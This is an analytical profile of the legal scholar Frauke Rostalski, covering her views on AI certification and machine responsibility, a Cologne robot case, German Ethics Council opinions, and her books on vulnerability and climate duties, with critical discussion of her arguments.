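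In 2019 Rostalski and the Bonn philosopher Markus Gabriel published a white paper with computer scientists from the institute and other colleagues. It proposed testing AI applications for fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, security and data protection, all within the limits of law and ethics. In 2021 the institute published a detailed catalogue for testers and developers, who start by asking what could go wrong in the particular application. Fairness, for example, is crucial when software sorts job applications but hardly matters when it looks for faulty screws. The criteria can also conflict, since the most accurate system may be the hardest to explain.

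The catalogue is the most tangible result so far, and the chair still lists "Zertifizierte KI" ("Certified AI") as a current project. One difficulty is that a certificate covers only the version tested, and an update soon afterwards may make it worthless.

Rostalski has sat on the institute's board of trustees since May 2020, according to *Abfrage Interessenerklärung* ("Declaration of Interests"), a form she completed for the Ethics Council. Such boards advise an institute but don't own it, and she was already working with this one before she joined. Her seat is still relevant when she recommends certification, because the institute benefits if testing becomes common.

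She thinks that the more deeply an application affects people's interests, the more the state has to regulate it, and she does not regard certification as a substitute for law. In 2021 she and Erik Weiss published an article on the European Commission's draft of the AI Act, which is now mainly of historical interest. The EU adopted the Act in 2024. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and other duties take effect in stages. Rostalski and Weiss have since worked on a handbook chapter about those bans. For the riskiest systems, the Act has turned much of what was voluntary in 2019 into a legal duty.

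### Who answers for a machine

In a podcast from October 2020, Rostalski said that a machine could not be guilty of anything, at least for now. Wendland, Lahn and Vetter (2021) published the transcript in *Wir müssen auf Weitsicht fahren und fragen* ("We Must Look Far Ahead and Ask").

Her answer differs between civil and criminal law. In civil law, which determines who pays for damage, she could see the point of treating a self-driving car as an "e-person" with a fund behind it. The law already treats companies as persons, which works because they have money to pay for damage. Criminal law concerns whether someone deserves blame, and having a fund doesn't make a car blameworthy.

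Rostalski sees responsibility as something people ascribe to one another. If a robot injures somebody, most people will hold the human behind it responsible, and as long as they do, she sees no purpose in calling the robot responsible as well. She adds that concepts are tools and that society may one day use the concept of responsibility differently. In that case the robot would also have rights, because in her view whoever has duties can expect others to have duties in return.

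Taken alone, this makes responsibility depend too much on opinion. Rostalski mentioned that medieval courts punished animals, and she clearly thinks we know better now. But people at the time apparently held the animals responsible. To say they were wrong, she needs a standard that doesn't depend on what most people believe.

Her books on criminal law offer a criterion, the ability to understand a rule and be guided by it. In the podcast she said that computers process signs without grasping their meaning, whereas people respond to reasons. This is the better argument, though it needs more defence than it did in 2020. Current language models follow written rules, discuss the reasons for them and sometimes point out exceptions. One can still deny that they understand any of it, but no longer because they can't do these things.

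When asked, she also accepted that a machine could in theory be conscious while society refused to recognise it. She thought that if machines could suffer, they might have a claim to protection even without being responsible for anything. She would deal with animals first, since we already know that they suffer.

#### When nobody was careless

Lasse Quarck takes the opposite view in *Die künstliche Intelligenz in der Strafrechtsdogmatik* ("Artificial Intelligence in Criminal Law Doctrine"). A self-learning system may cause harm even though its manufacturer, programmer and user all took proper care. None of them is then guilty of negligence. Quarck finds this intolerable because people would lose confidence in the law, and proposes punishing the AI itself once it is advanced enough.

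In a 2026 review of the book in KriPoZ, Gunnar Spilgies objected that Quarck assumes the need for punishment that he sets out to prove, and that the same reasoning would justify punishing children. People lose confidence in a rule when someone they regard as capable of defying it does so and gets away with it. A falling tree does not have this effect, and it remains to be shown that a robot does.

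Rostalski conceded in the podcast that responsibility becomes complicated when nobody can see how an AI system reached its result. Her theory of conduct norms suggests, though she did not say so there, that people who could not have foreseen the harm broke no rule and are not criminally liable. The injured person still needs compensation, which the e-person's fund could help provide. But releasing an unpredictable machine among people may itself be careless, so there should be fewer such cases than Quarck fears.

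#### The Cologne robot

In October 2026 a real case drew attention to these questions. A robot had allegedly touched a girl sexually during a livestream in central Cologne. According to RTL's *Roboter soll 16-Jährige begrapscht haben* (2026) ("Robot Alleged to Have Groped 16-Year-Old"), the police seized the robot and were investigating whether someone had controlled it remotely.

The news network RND's interview with Rostalski appeared in the Walsroder Zeitung's *Sexuelle Belästigung durch Roboter?* (2026) ("Sexual Harassment by a Robot?"). She pointed out that the girl described a deliberate act, while the suspect said the robot had bumped into her by accident. Because no court had established the facts, Rostalski would not treat either version as settled. She said that insult and sexual harassment were possible offences if the girl's account was accurate.

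Both offences require intention. If someone deliberately steered the robot into the girl, the robot was that person's instrument, and its technology matters little in deciding blame. A court might still have to decide whether contact through a machine counts as physically touching someone, as the offence of sexual harassment requires. If the operator was merely clumsy, neither offence applies. The hardest case would be a robot that moved on its own in a way nobody had intended. The court would then have to consider what its operator knew about it and whether it was safe to let it walk through a crowd.

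## The German Ethics Council and the books for a general public

Rostalski joined the German Ethics Council in April 2020, a few weeks into Germany's first Covid lockdown. Much of the council's work over the next two years concerned how far the state may restrict some people's freedom to protect others. Her two books for general readers are about versions of the same problem.

### How the council works

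A 2007 law provides for 26 members on the German Ethics Council. The federal government and the Bundestag each nominate half, and the President of the Bundestag appoints them all. Most are academics in fields such as medicine, theology, philosophy, law and economics. Members of a federal or state parliament or government cannot belong to the Council. Council members serve four-year terms without a salary, for at most two terms.

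The council meets once a month, usually in Berlin. The government or the Bundestag can commission an opinion, but the council can also choose its own subjects. A small working group writes a draft, which the full council debates and votes on. The opinions are only advisory. In December 2021 the council backed a wider duty to be vaccinated against Covid, but four months later the Bundestag voted against introducing one.

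Closed meetings are confidential, so outsiders often learn the result of a vote but not who voted which way. But members may disclose their own votes, and those who disagree can have a dissent printed with the opinion, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) ("Annual Report 2025"). Anyone looking for Rostalski's own view needs a dissent or something she said herself, because her name in the list of members at the back of an opinion is little evidence of what she thought.

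The President of the Bundestag reappointed her in 2024, according to the Universität zu Köln. The new council first met that November with only 25 members because the Bundestag had rejected the far-right AfD's candidate, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Pressemitteilung 08/2024* (2024) ("Press Release 08/2024"). In July 2026, Rostalski was still one of 23 members. Her second and last term should run until 2028.

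She names three priorities on her German Ethics Council profile: progress in medicine and biotechnology, the digital transformation, and "vulnerability and freedom". In 2025 she belonged to the working group on long-term care, which was still preparing its opinion the following summer. The opinion is meant to cover the dignity and self-determination of people who need care, the position of their carers, and who should pay. She also helped prepare a conference in Heidelberg on the role of science in politics.

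### Vaccination and assisted suicide

German courts test a restriction of a basic right in four steps. The restriction must pursue a legitimate aim, be suitable for achieving it, and be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would work as well. The burden must also be in proportion to the gain. The German Ethics Council applied this test in its *Ethical Orientation on the Issue of General Mandatory Vaccination* (2021), which the federal and state governments had requested three weeks earlier. It held that the state may not force adults to be vaccinated for their own good, since people may refuse treatment that would help them. A general duty to be vaccinated would have to protect others, for example by keeping hospitals able to cope.

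The council adopted the recommendation by 20 votes to 4, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Pressemitteilung 08/2021* (2021) ("Press Release 08/2021"), which gives the count without names. The German Ethics Council's *Press Release 08/2021* (2021) explains that 13 of the 20 wanted mandatory vaccination for all adults, while the other seven wanted it only for people at high risk, such as the elderly.

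Keller (2021), in *Die Impfpflicht als letzte Möglichkeit ist gerechtfertigt* ("A Vaccination Duty Is Justified as a Last Resort"), quotes remarks Rostalski made to a Cologne newspaper shortly before the vote. She said that a vaccination duty could not be justified for people who had no raised risk of ending up in intensive care with Covid. She also doubted that the state had tried everything else first. Unless she changed her mind, she wasn't one of the thirteen. But her remarks fit both the position of the seven and a vote against, so they don't show how she voted.

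Her view makes most sense if the aim is to keep intensive care beds free. A healthy 25-year-old is unlikely to need one, so vaccinating her frees hardly any. But she may still infect her grandmother. Sigrid Graumann, who led the council's working group on the pandemic, made this point in the interview with Keller, arguing that people who refuse vaccination restrict the freedom of others. The strength of this argument depends on how well the vaccine prevents transmission, and by that winter the council itself was warning that protection against infection declined with time.

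Assisted suicide was closer to Rostalski's own field. In Germany, suicide is not a crime, and neither is helping someone who has freely decided on it, but killing a person at their own request is. The difference can depend on whether the patient takes a drug himself or someone else administers it. If the patient was severely confused and the decision was not really his own, the person who helped him may be guilty of homicide.

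In February 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a ban on organised assistance with suicide, and parliament has not agreed on new rules since. The Deutscher Ethikrat's *Suizid* (2022) ("Suicide"), published that September, sets out what makes a decision to end one's life free and responsible. Broadly, the decision must be informed, well considered, settled and the person's own. The council also called for better suicide prevention.

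Rostalski had already published an article of her own on the criteria for an autonomous death, "Freiheit und Sterben" ("Freedom and Dying"), in 2021. She published another in the spring of 2022, assessing the bills then before parliament. These two articles are a better guide to her views than the council's opinion. The problem they deal with remains open. In 2025 critics were still pointing out that the person who helps has to judge whether the decision is free.

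### AI and children online

In March 2023 the council published *Mensch und Maschine* ("Humans and Machines"), its opinion on artificial intelligence. Its main test is whether giving a task to a machine expands or reduces people's ability to act and to direct their own lives. A program that checks scans for tumours may pass if it gives a doctor more time and a second opinion. It fails if the doctor gradually loses the ability to read scans or no longer dares to contradict the program. The council applied the test to medicine, schools, public communication and public administration.

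Rostalski's case against robot judges fits this test quite well, but that is weak evidence that she shaped the opinion, because many people who write on AI and law would accept the test. Judith Simon, a philosopher of digital ethics, is the member who has presented the opinion in public, most recently at an education fair in Cologne in March 2026.

Simon also led the work on the council's June 2026 opinion on children in the digital world. The President of the Bundestag, Julia Klöckner, had asked the council to consider a social media ban like the one in Australia, where under-16s have not been allowed their own accounts since December 2025. The council advised against new legal age limits, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Infobrief* (2026) ("Newsletter"). It judged the question by the child's welfare, which it divided into protection from harm, the chance to take part in life online,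 and learning to do so safely. A ban serves only the first of these, and teenagers can often get round it. Some age checks also collect identity documents or biometric data from everyone.

The council would rather put pressure on the companies. It wants to ban design features that encourage excessive use, for adults as well as children, and to give parents much better tools to control what a child can open. Where an age check is needed, it should normally take place on the device. The council also wants youth protection law to take more account of generative AI.

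Members agreed on the text at a retreat in April 2026. Rostalski may well have argued over it there, but the annual report for 2025 names only Simon for this subject. Rostalski's working groups that year were on care and the Heidelberg conference, so there is no good reason to credit her with either of the digital opinions.

### *Die vulnerable Gesellschaft*

*Die vulnerable Gesellschaft. Die neue Verletzlichkeit als Herausforderung der Freiheit* ("The Vulnerable Society: The New Vulnerability as a Challenge to Freedom") came out in March 2024. The book has fewer than 200 pages and reached the shortlist for that year's German Non-Fiction Prize. Its title refers to the third of Rostalski's priorities on the council, which two years earlier had published an opinion on vulnerability and resilience in the pandemic.

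Rostalski uses "vulnerability" to mean how easily people come to harm and how little they can do to cope with it. Its opposite is resilience. Everybody is vulnerable to some degree, and the law has always protected people from being hit or robbed. In her view, people now count more things as injuries and expect more help from the state in avoiding them. The state usually helps by forbidding something, which reduces freedom. Sometimes the people it protects also lose a choice, because the state decides for them which risks are worth running.

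She sees a similar change in public debate and calls it *Diskursvulnerabilität* ("discourse vulnerability"). If people experience an opposing opinion as an injury, they have a reason to end the discussion, which makes it harder to settle anything by argument in a democracy.

Until a few years ago, someone who sent a synagogue a letter abusing Jews in general could be hard to prosecute under German law. The letter insulted no particular person, and because it was private, it often did not count as public incitement. In 2021 parliament closed this gap by making it an offence to send unsolicited messages that attack the dignity of a group to which the recipient belongs. Few people will object to a ban on such letters, but prosecutors and courts must now decide which messages attack dignity and which merely offend, and cautious people may say less than the law allows. In a 2023 chapter on digital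 hate, Rostalski asked how much the criminal law can require people to tolerate.

The sociologist Alan Schink reviewed the book for the website socialnet in 2025. He found it a little theoretical and dry in places, but well worth reading and relevant to disputes over the pandemic, climate, gender and rearmament.

The argument has some problems that this friendly reception passes over. One is that "vulnerability" covers two rather different things. An 85-year-old with weak lungs was vulnerable to Covid in a way that doctors could measure, however tough she was, while a student who finds a lecture hurtful is vulnerable in another sense. A society might be right to do a great deal for the first and very little for the second, and a general account of growing vulnerability makes that harder to argue.

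It is also not obvious that protection has been gaining on freedom in every area of law. In recent years Germany has repealed its ban on advertising abortions and legalised cannabis for adults, and its highest court has recognised a right to seek help with suicide. Protection can also add to freedom, as when a woman who no longer receives threats starts speaking in public again. Rostalski can accept this, since her theory of conduct norms has always allowed prohibitions that protect other people. But then the useful task is to compare the freedom each law adds with the freedom it takes away.

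### The climate dissent

The clearest statement of Rostalski's views in any council document is a dissent on climate policy. At a conference in 2022, school students had urged the council to take up climate change. Rostalski joined the working group that prepared the opinion, as the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Öffentliche Anhörung* (2023) ("Public Hearing") records. In March 2024, 21 of the 24 members approved the opinion. The other three, Rostalski, the lawyer Steffen Augsberg and the theologian Franz-Josef Bormann, wrote a six-page dissent, which the council printed at the end of the opinion.

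The majority wanted Germany to meet its commitments under the Paris Agreement, chiefly by raising the price of carbon and returning money to residents. They thought the public debate focused too much on individual consumers, since living without high emissions can still take "moral heroism". But according to the German Ethics Council's English summary, individuals still have a moral duty to co-operate, and should reconsider how they live and change it as far as is possible and reasonable.

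The three dissenters accepted that climate change is one of humanity's great tasks. They objected, among other things, that the majority never explained why climate change should come before other tasks, such as hunger, or how to calculate the minimum standard of living it wanted to guarantee everyone. They also thought money could not compensate people who depend on a car because of illness, age or where they live.

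Their main objection was based on suitability, the second step of the proportionality test. They argued that even very large cuts in Germany hardly change global emissions, and that other countries will probably burn the fuel that Germans save. A measure that doesn't help the climate is unsuitable, in their view, so it can't justify restricting anyone's freedom, however urgent the problem. They considered the hope that other countries would follow Germany's example far too uncertain to make such measures suitable. They also saw telling citizens to organise for climate protection as illiberal moralising.

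Their warning that extensive carbon pricing could become a way to monitor private life seems exaggerated. Suppliers pay Germany's carbon price on fuel and pass it on at the pump, so nobody needs to know where a driver is going.

The argument about suitability is more serious, but it relies on a stricter standard than German constitutional law does. In its recommendation on vaccination, the council had explained that a measure is suitable if it at least promotes its purpose, so even a small contribution is enough. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly about climate policy in 2021, when it held that the state cannot escape its responsibility by pointing to emissions elsewhere. To prove that German cuts are unsuitable, the dissenters would have to show that savings in Germany lead to extra emissions abroad, and that these cancel out nearly all of the savings.

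### *Wer soll was tun?*

Rostalski expanded the argument into a book, *Wer soll was tun?* ("Who Should Do What?"), which C.H. Beck published in 2025. According to the table of contents at the bookseller Lehmanns, she suggests in one section that the council's opinion belongs to an ethics of good intentions. Her first book also dealt with inner attitudes, and was about keeping them out of criminal law.

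Rostalski, in *Wer soll was tun?*, concludes that nobody currently has a duty to reduce their emissions. Her reasoning is roughly this:

1. Nobody can have a duty, legal or moral, to do something that cannot contribute to its purpose.
2. Climate change is a global problem, and only action on a global scale can solve it.
3. No effective international system exists at present. She calls the Paris Agreement a blunt sword.
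4. Without such a system, the sacrifices of a single country or person come to nothing, and may even make matters worse.
5. So neither Germany nor its citizens are obliged to make them. Politicians are obliged to work for an effective global arrangement.

She adds that much of the public argument is about displaying the right attitude. Oat milk and electric cars have become signs of being a better person, and the resentment this causes makes sensible discussion harder.

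Two of her colleagues on the council, Grunwald and Schlögl-Flierl (2024), had already defended the opposite view in *Der Deutsche Ethikrat eckt mit seiner Stellungnahme zur Klimagerechtigkeit an* ("The German Ethics Council Causes Controversy with Its Opinion on Climate Justice"). They wrote that nothing happens if everyone waits for the others. Other countries' unwillingness to act is a fact, they argued, and what anyone ought to do does not follow from a fact alone. In their view, people who help to cause the problem, benefit from it and are able to act have a responsibility regardless.

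This doesn't quite address Rostalski's argument. She claims that Germans' restraint has no effect, not that they may pollute because others do. Whether an action has an effect is relevant to whether anyone must perform it. For example, nobody has a duty to throw a rope to a lifeboat that is out of reach.

A better reply starts from how small contributions add up. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand wounded men dying of thirst in a desert, and a thousand people who each have a pint of water. They can pour it into a cart that will take the water to the men, who will share it equally. Each pint poured in gives the men one more pint between them, but each man gets only a thousandth of it, which he will not notice. Any donor could therefore say that their pint makes no difference, and if all of them reason this way, the men get nothing.

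Carbon dioxide works in much the same way, because warming rises roughly in line with the total amount people have emitted. In "Against Denialism" (2019), the philosopher John Broome argued that even one person's emissions can be expected to do some harm, though the harm is spread too thinly for anyone to trace.

Rostalski's fourth premise amounts to the claim that when one person cuts emissions, others emit more and offset part of the reduction. When a German family drives less, oil becomes very slightly cheaper and someone elsewhere uses a little more. The offset can be large for flights within Europe, because the EU caps total emissions from these flights and from industry. If an airline needs fewer permits, another company can buy them, although the EU now cancels some of the surplus.

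For most emissions, however, the leak seems to be fairly small. In 2014, the economists Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion compared earlier studies of national and regional climate policies and found that, on average, about 14 per cent of the savings reappeared as emissions elsewhere. The estimates vary and come mostly from models, but they are far below 100 per cent. Unless they are badly wrong, most of the savings do reduce total emissions, and the fourth premise is false as a general claim.

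Rostalski also rejects the idea that Germany can lead by example. She may be right that few governments will make sacrifices because they admire Germany's. But solar power suggests that one country can still make a difference by lowering the price of clean technology. From 2000 Germany guaranteed generous prices for solar electricity, at considerable cost to its consumers, and the resulting demand helped make panels cheap worldwide. Countries with little interest in German climate policy now install them to save money.

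None of this shows how much any one person must give up. Rostalski turns to that question in her last chapter, "Freiheit oder Leben" ("Freedom or Life"). She argues that even in a crisis the protection of life is not absolute, and that human dignity involves more than survival. That argument doesn't depend on the leaking cart. Someone who accepts a duty to cut emissions can still ask whether it requires an elderly man in a village without a bus to sell his car.
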